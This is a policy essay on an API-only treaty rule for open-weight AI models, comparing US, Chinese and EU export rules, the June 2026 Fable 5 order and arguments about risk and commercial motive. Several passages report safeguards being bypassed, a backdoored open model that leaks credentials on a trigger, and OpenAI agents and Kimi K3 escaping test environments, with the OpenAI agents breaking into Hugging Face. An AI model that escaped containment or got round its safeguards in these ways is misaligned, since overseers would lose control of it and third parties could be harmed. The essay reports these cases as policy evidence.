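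American companies disagree about whether to restrict open-weight models. Many signed an open letter against regulating them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later joined. Microsoft and Google sell access to Chinese open models, so they have a commercial interest in keeping those models available. The New York Times reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been lobbying privately for restrictions on Chinese models, which would reduce the pressure on their prices. If that is right, OpenAI has publicly supported openness while privately asking for limits on its cheapest competitors.

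Unlike an API-only treaty rule, a selective ban would depend on where a model came from. It would stop American companies from offering a banned Chinese model even through an API, but an American model with the same abilities could stay available for download. The burden would fall on Chinese developers and their American hosts. If the United States proposed an API-only treaty rule after introducing such bans, Chinese officials would have some reason to suspect that the rule's purpose was commercial.

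Another idea in the American debate is to let US companies openly release a model only if it is no more capable than the best Chinese model that anyone can already download. The argument is that such a release would add little danger, because a user could get the same abilities from the Chinese model. American open-weight developers could then keep up with their Chinese competitors but never overtake them.

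Under that policy, Moonshot's releases would partly determine what Nvidia could publish. The American limit would rise the same day Moonshot released a much better model, but would stay where it was if Chinese officials tightened the licensing of new open releases. The limit would also depend on which tests officials used to compare models, since Chinese models trail by more months in cybersecurity than in general ability. A limit based on the general tests could let an American company publish a model more useful for cyberattacks than anything already public.

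### France and the European Union

France is the clearest case of a country whose main AI company, Mistral, depends on customers holding the weights. Mistral gives the French government a domestic alternative to American providers, mostly through the models it installs on customers' own machines. An API-only rule would therefore hurt France much more by ending those installations than by ending public downloads.

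The French government has defended companies like Mistral before. In November 2023, during negotiations on the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which other products are built and suggested codes of conduct instead. The final Act has binding rules, with an exemption for open-source models unless they pose what the law calls "systemic risk".

Under the EU AI Act's Article 53, a developer that publishes a model's weights and information about its architecture under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep detailed technical documentation for regulators or write documentation for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

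Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its developer loses the exemption. It has to notify the European Commission, though it may argue that the model doesn't really pose such a risk. If the presumption stands, the developer must provide all the documentation and also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce any systemic risks;
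- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against cyberattacks and theft.

These duties fit published weights badly. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't protect it from theft, and it may never hear of an incident on someone else's servers. But the Act doesn't forbid publishing weights, so a company that could show it had dealt with the risks could still release a model trained with 10^26 FLOP.

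The licence can matter as much as the compute. Mistral Large 2, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the threshold, but it would not have qualified for the exemption at any size because Mistral had released it under a licence that allowed only research and non-commercial use. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that require some commercial users to make a separate agreement, as Moonshot's licence for K3 does. Apertus, the Swiss model, has an ordinary open-source licence and used about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so its makers keep the exemption.

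Mistral has been ambivalent about the Act. In July 2025 its chief executive and other European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in applying it. That same month, Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice that explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act, though Meta refused to sign. Mistral evidently thought it could accept the duties, even though it wanted more time. The duties would still let it install a model for a bank in Paris, which an API-only rule might not.

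### From a national limit to a treaty limit

The Chinese draft is good evidence that China would accept some limits on publishing weights. Officials have named thresholds, discussed them with the companies and started to record exports. They have also treated API access as acceptable where the transfer of weights is not. Parts of an API-only rule would therefore be familiar to officials in Beijing, and some of the administrative work would already be done.

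The Chinese draft is much weaker evidence that China would accept such a rule from a treaty, partly because the thresholds are far apart. The lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, is a hundredth of the draft's compute threshold. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, which has only 17 billion active parameters, would exceed that cap if it was trained on more than about 9.8 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a recent model. Neither its compute nor its size would bring it under the Chinese draft.

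Export controls also don't restrict sharing weights within a country. Under the Chinese draft, Moonshot could give the weights of an unpublished model to a Chinese bank, a chipmaker or the army without an export licence. The American diffusion rule would likewise have let Anthropic share its weights with another American company. A treaty's API-only rule, however, would apply inside each country as well, and foreign inspectors would check compliance. A state could want to keep its best models from foreigners and, for the same reason, not want anyone to interfere with its own use of them.

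| Measure | Closed weights | Published weights | Use at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| US diffusion rule (withdrawn) | Licence for export from 10^26 operations | Exempt | No limit |
| US order on two Anthropic models (revoked) | No access for foreign nationals | Not covered | Forbidden for foreign nationals |
| Chinese Announcement 48 (draft) | Licence for export of covered models | Already public: exempt; new releases: automatic licence | No limit |
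| EU AI Act (in force) | Duties for the developer | Fewer duties up to 10^25 FLOP, full duties above | Same duties as for foreign models |
| API-only rule in a treaty (hypothetical) | Approved hosts only | No official distribution | Approved hosts only |

A government can also drop its own rule when it becomes inconvenient. The diffusion rule lasted about four months and the order on Anthropic's models less than four weeks. China's Ministry of Commerce says it will adjust the catalogue as technology changes, and it can grant or refuse ordinary licences case by case. Officials who like the draft because it gives them this freedom could dislike a treaty with the same threshold, especially if they share the Hong Kong commentary's view of the controls as bargaining chips, since a treaty would fix how China could use them.

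The absence of an American rule on published weights doesn't show that the United States would reject a shared one, because a state that refuses to limit only its own developers might accept a limit that also binds its rivals. American opponents of restrictions on open weights often argue that users would simply turn to Chinese models, and a treaty that covered those models would answer that objection. The idea of tying American releases to the Chinese level also depends on a comparison with Chinese models.

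The European case is different because the AI Act already applies there and treats French, American and Chinese developers alike. The Act shows that France and the other member states can accept a compute threshold that carries real duties, even though three of their governments at first opposed binding rules. But the member states had a vote on the Act's terms, and it still lets Mistral publish and install its models. The United States and China would probably write most of a compute treaty, so France could have little say in a rule that stopped Mistral from installing its models.

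## How would the rules fall on countries that build on foreign models?

Most countries have no company that trains leading models, so a restricted-use rule would hurt them by reducing their access to other countries' models. Some of their firms and public bodies pay for a foreign API, often an American one. Others download weights, often Chinese, and adapt them. An API-only rule would mainly hurt those that download weights, while sealed escrow would mainly hurt those that pay for an API.

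### National models on foreign weights

In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, billed as the country's largest model and partly funded by Geniac, the government's national AI programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the model's configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek-V3. Abeja, another Japanese developer funded by Geniac, built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model. A laboratory that starts from a finished model doesn't have to pay for the main training run and can spend its money on text in Japanese or Malay.

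The Indian start-up Sarvam AI built its 2025 model Sarvam-M on Mistral Small, a French model with 24 billion parameters, though it has also trained models from scratch. In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health built UlizaLlama on Meta's Llama 2 to answer new mothers' questions in Swahili.

An API-only rule would affect these projects only if the foreign model they build on was over the cap. The table uses the formula for training compute and a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

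| National model | Foreign model underneath | Is that model over the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan | DeepSeek-V3, China | Yes, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Abeja's model, Japan | Qwen, China | Yes, if it has more than about 9 billion parameters |
| Sea-Lion, Singapore | Qwen, China | Yes, if it has more than about 9 billion parameters |
| Sarvam-M, India | Mistral Small, France | Yes, if Mistral used more than about 7 trillion tokens |
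| UlizaLlama, Kenya | Llama 2 7B, United States | No, at about 8 × 10^22 FLOP |

The 9 billion figure is based on Qwen-2.5 72B, whose training compute of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP implies about 18 trillion training tokens. With that many tokens, training any model with more than about 9 billion parameters takes more than 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would probably not affect any of the five projects.

The drafters would also have to decide how to count a derivative's training. If they counted only the extra training, anyone could free an over-cap model from the rule by fine-tuning it for a few minutes, so they would presumably count the original run as well. Rakuten AI 3.0 would then be an over-cap model. Rakuten could apply to become an approved host, and people who use the model through Rakuten's services might not notice a difference. But Rakuten could not give the weights to a hospital or university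 that wanted to run the model itself.

The separate limit on post-training in Scher and colleagues' draft would matter less here. A laboratory could train DeepSeek-V3 on about 45 billion tokens of Japanese before it needed the inspectors' approval, and on about 450 billion before it reached the 10^23 FLOP limit. That is enough for a good deal of local-language work, if the laboratory is allowed to hold the weights.

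### What download figures leave out

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper reported in The Wire China in mid-2026 that 41 per cent of the models people download from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, even though China blocks the site. That year, Cheung and Wang reported a count of more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives, which also suggests wide use abroad.

Neither figure shows how much a country depends on Chinese models. Rakuten needs to download DeepSeek-V3 only once to serve millions of people, while an automated testing system might download a small model every day. A download count doesn't show whether anyone kept using the model or what for, and it misses everyone who uses a copy on somebody else's server. It also counts a model that fits on a phone the same as one that needs a rack of chips, although only the larger one is likely to be over a cap. Derivative counts can likewise include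 compressed copies and hobby projects along with national models.

The few named cases are better evidence of dependence, though most come from rich Asian countries. In these cases, governments have put public money into models they could not have had without foreign weights.

### What a copy of the weights allows

Shivam (2026) writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that businesses with a model's weights have more control over where it runs, what happens to their data and what it costs to operate. An API-only rule would leave some of that control in place if a country had its own approved host.

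| What the user wants | Own copy of the weights | API from a foreign developer | API from an approved host at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| To work offline | Yes | No | Only on a closed network that the host serves |
| To fine-tune in a local language | Yes, up to any limit on post-training | Only with the developer's tools | Only with the host's tools |
| To keep data in the country | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
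| To predict costs | Yes, since they are mostly hardware and power | Only as far as the contract fixes the price | Only as far as the contract fixes the price |
| To prevent a foreign cut-off | Yes, for the model it already has | No | Partly, since someone could withdraw the host's approval |

Running a model on rented chips has a predictable cost, but not necessarily a low one. At $3 per chip-hour, renting the 16 H100s needed to run DeepSeek-V3 properly costs about $420,000 a year, regardless of use. A small hospital would do better with an API. A national health service with millions of queries might save money by running its own copy, and would avoid API price rises like that of Zhipu, which roughly doubled its average price in eight months.

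The effect on language support is harder to measure in money. A foreign developer decides which languages are worth its effort, and the tools it offers through an API may not allow the long training on local text that a little-used language needs. People who have the weights can do that training themselves, and they can also examine the model. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the trend against open models reduces Europe's ability to audit AI independently.

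However, a copy of the weights is of little use without chips. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. A country that can't afford to run DeepSeek-V3 must use a hosted version or a small model like UlizaLlama, and even the lowest proposed cap would leave many small models available to download. Countries that can run and adapt large models but have not trained one at the frontier, such as Japan, Singapore and India, would therefore probably lose the most from an API-only rule.

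### The order of 12 June 2026

The American order that stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed foreign users how quickly a government could end their access. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, as versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public.

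Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any use by foreign nationals. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, took effect immediately. The company blocked Americans too because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In the company's tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tried could write the same exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026)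 cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that had caused the alarm was misleading.

**The legal basis** was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, identifies two grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
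- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter treated access through an API as a "release" of controlled technology. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the rule on military intelligence to every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

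The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes them as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, ending the order after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

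To get the export restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that OpenAI had meanwhile agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 Sol first to partners the administration had approved. Foreign users therefore had to wait for OpenAI's model too, even though it was not under an export order.

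### Who lost access, and how they reacted

India had a lot to lose. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* describes it as Claude's second-largest market, with 5.8 per cent of Claude.ai use. Indian organisations had joined Project Glasswing weeks before, and Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that some companies and government agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence. Tata Consultancy Services had just announced a deal for 50,000 Claude licences.

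Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, interviewed Indian executives about the damage. Neehar Pathare, who runs the security company 63SATS Cybertech, said banks would have to go back to older tools and fixing a vulnerability would take weeks instead of hours. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another security company, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but losing Mythos 5 was a setback. Desai's view seems more accurate for most users. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few people could have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working.

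The political reaction was much larger than the immediate loss. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission called the episode further evidence that Europe needed technological sovereignty. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Marc Warner, who heads the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that almost nobody had previously taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously, and that Europe had no ready alternative.

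In South Korea, The Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) recommended relying less on foreign APIs and using models from several companies and countries. It also called for South Korea to make itself indispensable to the AI industry, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Most of these people asked for domestic models or more computing power, and few mentioned open weights. One exception was Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, who urges the Indian government in The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) to make sure organisations adopt smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. The government took two other routes. An official told Das and Aryan that it would raise the lost access through diplomatic channels, and Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On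 Indigenous AI Infra Development* that it began a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

### Was it a "kill switch"?

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, called the order the arrival of the "kill switch" people had long warned about. It argued that the United States was deliberately targeting foreign users, partly to stop Chinese laboratories from training on the models' outputs.

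Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees. He cites press reports that American officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone. Export controls, which by design treat foreigners differently from Americans, were the only strong legal tool the officials could use immediately. Americans also lost access, which would be odd if the aim was to put Europe at a disadvantage.

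This argument is convincing about the shutdown but less so about how the government ended it. American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The government may not have set out to exclude allies, but it restored access to Americans first once it had a choice. Christakis also accepts that the dependence is real, since one government's decision was enough to withdraw the models worldwide.

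An API-only rule would make this dependence harder to escape. A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June could use an older Claude model, switch to OpenAI or download a Chinese model. If the cap were set at 10^24 FLOP, the rule would end official downloads of nearly all the strongest open models. A country could still buy from both American and Chinese developers, so neither government could cut it off alone. But a treaty led by the American and Chinese governments would give them a reason to act together, for instance by denying API access to countries outside the coalition, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

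Domestic data centres would protect access only in some cases. The French council warns that hosting American services on French soil would not prevent a cut-off. If a French company held the weights as an approved host, it could physically keep the model running after an American order, but it might break the law or lose its approval. Unless the treaty guaranteed access, a country that relied on hosted models would be accepting the risk of a cut-off like the one it had just seen.

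### What the Shanghai organisation offers

On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, 29 states founded China's alternative, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with the UN secretary-general present. Zweifel-Keegan says it aims to promote open-source collaboration, narrow the digital divide between countries and make AI safe and accessible everywhere. China presents open models to poorer countries as a way to control their own digital infrastructure.

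These aims do not give members a right to any particular model. Moonshot and Alibaba can still keep their next models closed, and the Chinese government could withdraw the easier exports it has promised members. Homeland Security News Wire points out that an institution that can spread a resource "can also meter it".

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, with 24 signatories. It offers secure supplies of chips and minerals, and privileges such as faster passage for related shipments through the Panama Canal. Japan belongs to it, yet Japan's largest model is built on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, so countries evidently don't feel they have to get their chips and models from the same side.

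Governments without leading developers have endorsed open models in general terms. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN member states included open AI models among "digital public goods", provided the models respect privacy and other laws and do no harm. In the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries called for AI to be open and inclusive but did not define "open". A government could cite either text against an API-only rule. Supporters of the rule could answer that the Compact covers only harmless models and that cheap API access would also be inclusive.

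### What these countries would keep

Under an API-only rule, laboratories in Tokyo and Singapore would still have their copies of DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen, but might no longer be able to use them legally. Some drafters might exempt existing copies, as the Chinese export draft exempts weights already public. Under a strict version of the rule, a university with a copy would have to become an approved host or stop running it. Such a rule would also make a state that obeyed the treaty lose more than one that did not enforce it.

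Countries that import models may also have reasons to want a restriction. Loke and Casper note that people with limited computing budgets could modify open models to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that such models cross borders easily. A country without its own developers has no say over what Moonshot or Meta publishes, but criminals can still use those models against its hospitals and banks. The French council is suspicious of this argument, saying that claims of extreme danger are far from a scientific consensus and give large companies an excuse to keep control of the technology and its profits.

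Open-weight models are not a full replacement for the best closed models in cyber defence. Christakis criticises Europeans who said they were better off without Mythos, arguing that their banks and hospitals need its ability to find and repair vulnerabilities. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models were six to seven months behind in this field in October. A country worried mainly about cyberattacks might therefore value reliable access to an American API more than the right to download a Chinese model.

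Building on Chinese weights also creates dependence. The French council considers heavy reliance on either American or Chinese models a serious vulnerability. Zweifel-Keegan adds that adopting Chinese models ties a country's economy to the architecture and hardware that China chooses, and doubts that the country gains much autonomy. Rakuten also cannot control whether DeepSeek publishes a successor to V3.

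But an American order can cut off the API that a hospital is using today, while a Chinese order can only withhold the next set of weights. Losing that next set matters a great deal at present, because models fall behind within months. If a cap stopped larger training runs, the best weights already in circulation would stay useful for much longer. Countries that had downloaded them before the cut-off date and had the chips to run them would then be far better off than other countries.

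## Does a difference in risk justify the difference in burden?

An API-only rule would cost developers and countries that rely on published weights much more than those that rely on hosted models. Its supporters can admit this and still call the rule fair, because they think published models are more dangerous. Whether they are right depends partly on which standard of fairness they use:

- **Equal rules:** every developer has to obey the same restriction.
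- **Equal costs:** every developer loses the same share of its income.
- **Proportional costs:** each developer's loss matches the risk that its models create for other people.

An API-only rule meets the standard of equal rules, since neither Lockhart nor Openshaw may give out the weights of an over-cap model. It fails the standard of equal costs. In the earlier example of four companies, the closed laboratory lost nothing, while the company that installs models for customers lost at least 28 per cent of its income.

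It is harder to judge whether costs are proportional to risk. Suppose the rule costs Lockhart $1 million a year for inspections and costs Openshaw $23 million in lost sales. These costs are proportional only if Openshaw's model creates 23 times as much risk as Lockhart's, and nobody can measure that ratio. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Most supporters of the rule would probably accept a looser standard, that whoever creates more risk should bear more of the cost. An API-only rule meets that standard if published models are riskier.

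### The argument for treating publishers differently

The case for putting the heavier burden on publishers has three premises:

1. Nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights, and users can remove their safeguards.
2. Once a model is capable enough, this lets people do serious harm that they could not otherwise do.
3. Over-cap models are that capable.

If all three are true, states have a reason to ban the publishing of models above the cap, even though publishers lose more than closed laboratories do.

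**The first premise** has strong support from two government bodies that test models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused to develop working attacks on software flaws when the testers stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse, because people who run their own copy can remove the refusals.

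Safeguards on closed models fail too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI could respond by changing the service or banning a customer. Anthropic added a new filter to Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a way around the old one. Moonshot could not do the same for copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

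**The second premise** is hard to deny because it requires only that some level of capability be dangerous no matter who had it, but people disagree about where that level is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, which OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the top models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

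A good score on such a test doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and practice. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They argue that governments shouldn't wait for such misuse, because a model might spread before they discovered it was dangerous.

**The third premise** is the weakest. The best evidence on a very large open-weight model comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published four days before Moonshot uploaded the weights. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with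 six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models.

A second test used 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which would let an attacker take over the target, while the leading closed models achieved it for an average of 20 flaws. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Real attacks would often be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and nothing happened if the model set off an alarm.

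An attack of this kind could seriously damage a small hospital, but it is far less severe than the catastrophes the proposed treaties are meant to prevent. K3 is also one of the most capable models that a cap of 10^24 FLOP would cover. Apertus, the Swiss model, is over the same cap, and nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The third premise is therefore probably false for many of the models a low cap would restrict.

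It could quickly become true of more of them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. If the lag stayed the same, open-weight models would match those two between August and November. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps, and K3 had not done so by the end of July.

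### What is already available

Defenders of open weights reply that governments should compare each new model with what people can already use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the difference marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose to society. If anyone can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere, publishing another model adds very little risk.

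Anthropic said in June that other models already had the capability that led the US government to restrict Fable 5. The Next Web notes that supporters of open weights made the same argument a month later. Both argued that restricting one group of models would mainly take the capability away from people who obey the law.

But small increases can add up. If each release raised the total risk by 5 per cent, no single release would look alarming, yet fourteen would almost double it. The comparison can also go out of date, because later fine-tuning may make a model more dangerous than it was at release. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations don't systematically make the comparison.

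K3's marginal risk depends on whether the closed models it is compared with have their safeguards on. In the official tests of K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Someone who can't get around those safeguards may receive much less help from a stronger closed model than from K3, which did not refuse to attempt attacks during the tests. K3's marginal risk could therefore be substantial even though it scored well below the closed models.

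Marginal risk is a strong objection to covering models that are already public. If DeepSeek had to take down DeepSeek-V3, it would lose customers, but most of the risk would remain because other people would still have copies. Under the standard of proportional costs, DeepSeek might still have to pay for the risk it had created, much as a polluter pays for a spill nobody can clean up. But a government deciding whether to adopt the rule should care more about how much risk the rule would remove. For an unpublished model, such as K3 before 27 July, an API-only rule could still prevent most of the risk that publication would create.

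MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a ban could reduce the risk even after a model is published. Most people who want a dangerous model would have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on rented servers, and governments can regulate both. He compares this to gun control, which can improve public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. The comparison is poor for a small model that anyone can copy for free, but it works better for K3 because few people own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running it.

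### Defenders and researchers

Published weights also help people defend themselves. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in at the company in July 2026, it first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which also kept the stolen passwords and other attack data in-house.

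GLM-5.2 almost certainly exceeds a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Under an API-only rule, Hugging Face would have needed to become an approved host before the attack or find a provider willing to lift its safeguards at short notice. A treaty could arrange such access for known defenders, but a small company that did not expect an attack might not be among them.

Independent testing also depends on access to weights. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 without using Z.ai's API, and UK AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. A government institute could probably negotiate an exception to an API-only rule, but university researchers might find it harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

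None of this shows that openness helps defenders more than attackers. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The low price would help both hospitals that test their networks and criminals who attack them.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects attackers to have a particular advantage in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Software companies can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so openness may do more for defence in cybersecurity than in biology. A single rule for all models over the cap does not account for this difference.

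### Where would the users go?

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open models can make them harder to supervise. If people lose legal access and have no good alternative, some will turn to unofficial copies or to providers in countries with weaker rules. Governments would then know less about how people use the models.

His evidence for this is indirect. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite American export controls, which shows that people will evade controls on valuable hardware. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that employees ignore workplace bans, but many of those tools were presumably hosted services. Neither example shows how many people would run an unofficial copy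 of K3 if they could buy access through an API.

Gomes expects less of this displacement when governments combine restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. An API-only rule with low prices would come close to that arrangement, so his objection applies mostly to a rule that leaves poorer countries without affordable access. People who deliberately avoid supervision would still do so, he concedes, and they may also be the most dangerous users.

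If an API-only rule ended official downloads, people who used unofficial copies might also find it harder to tell a genuine model from an altered one. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes research in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open-weight models. The altered model leaked a software project's credentials when it encountered a trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to check a developer's digital signature before they use a model.

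### Reviewing models before release

The objections about marginal risk and harmless models both suggest testing each model instead of relying on compute alone. MacCarthy wants the US government to review all highly capable models before release, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration's voluntary review programme leaves out open models. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2 after keeping version 1.1 closed. He sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer model from the tests.

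MacCarthy proposes testing open and closed models under the same rules, but testers could do this in two ways. If they tested each model without its filters and monitoring, an open and a closed model with identical weights would get the same result. If they tested each model as the public would use it, the closed one could pass because of those safeguards while the open one failed. The second method measures risk better, but it would bring back much of the unequal burden on open-weight developers.

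Özcan and colleagues propose a similar system with several tiers of access. Developers could publish a model only if they had credible evidence that they had dealt with its risks. Otherwise, they could share it more narrowly. This evidence would be easy to provide for a weak model. But developers of a very capable model could hardly rely on safeguards that users can remove, so they would have to show that the model itself lacked dangerous abilities.

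Apertus could probably remain available under either proposal, so the burden would depend more on risk than it would under an API-only rule for every over-cap model. The reviewers would still need a rule for models that failed. MacCarthy would ban them and enforce the ban through download sites and cloud companies, with China's cooperation. A publisher whose model failed would bear the same kind of burden as under an API-only rule, but there would be evidence that its model was dangerous.

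### Misuse or loss of control

The answer also depends on which risk the agreement is meant to reduce. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can stop them. But much of the evidence about open-weight models concerns misuse, which means people deliberately using a model to cause harm.

Amodei also worries that an authoritarian government could build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers publication irrelevant to this danger, because such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army.

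| Aim of the agreement | Where most of the risk probably lies | Would an API-only rule put the cost there? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse | Capable models that anyone can download | Yes, but it would remove little of the risk from models already published |
| Prevent loss of control | The most capable models, which are mostly closed, and their use in AI research | Mostly not |
| Prevent a rival state from gaining military dominance | Models that the state keeps for its own use | No |

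There is a decent case for putting more of the burden on publishers of dangerous models if the aim is to prevent misuse. But an API-only rule mostly burdens the wrong developers if the aim is to prevent loss of control, because a closed laboratory could still use its over-cap models to automate its own research. That is one of the uses Scher and colleagues think governments may eventually have to control. Sealed escrow could restrict it, and would mainly burden closed laboratories.

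Several serious incidents in 2026 involved closed laboratories' own systems. In one, recounted in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. MacCarthy reports that K3 also escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Evidently, a model can misbehave in this way whether or not its weights are public.

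Publication could still make a loss of control harder to reverse. If a closed model began to behave dangerously, its developer could try to shut down every authorised copy, but nobody could do that for K3. Published weights also let many more groups build autonomous agents, and some of those groups will be careless. These are good reasons not to publish the most dangerous models, but they don't justify exempting closed laboratories' internal use.

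### Commercial motives

Many people suspect that the argument about risk is really about money. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration's adviser David Sacks, said this could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

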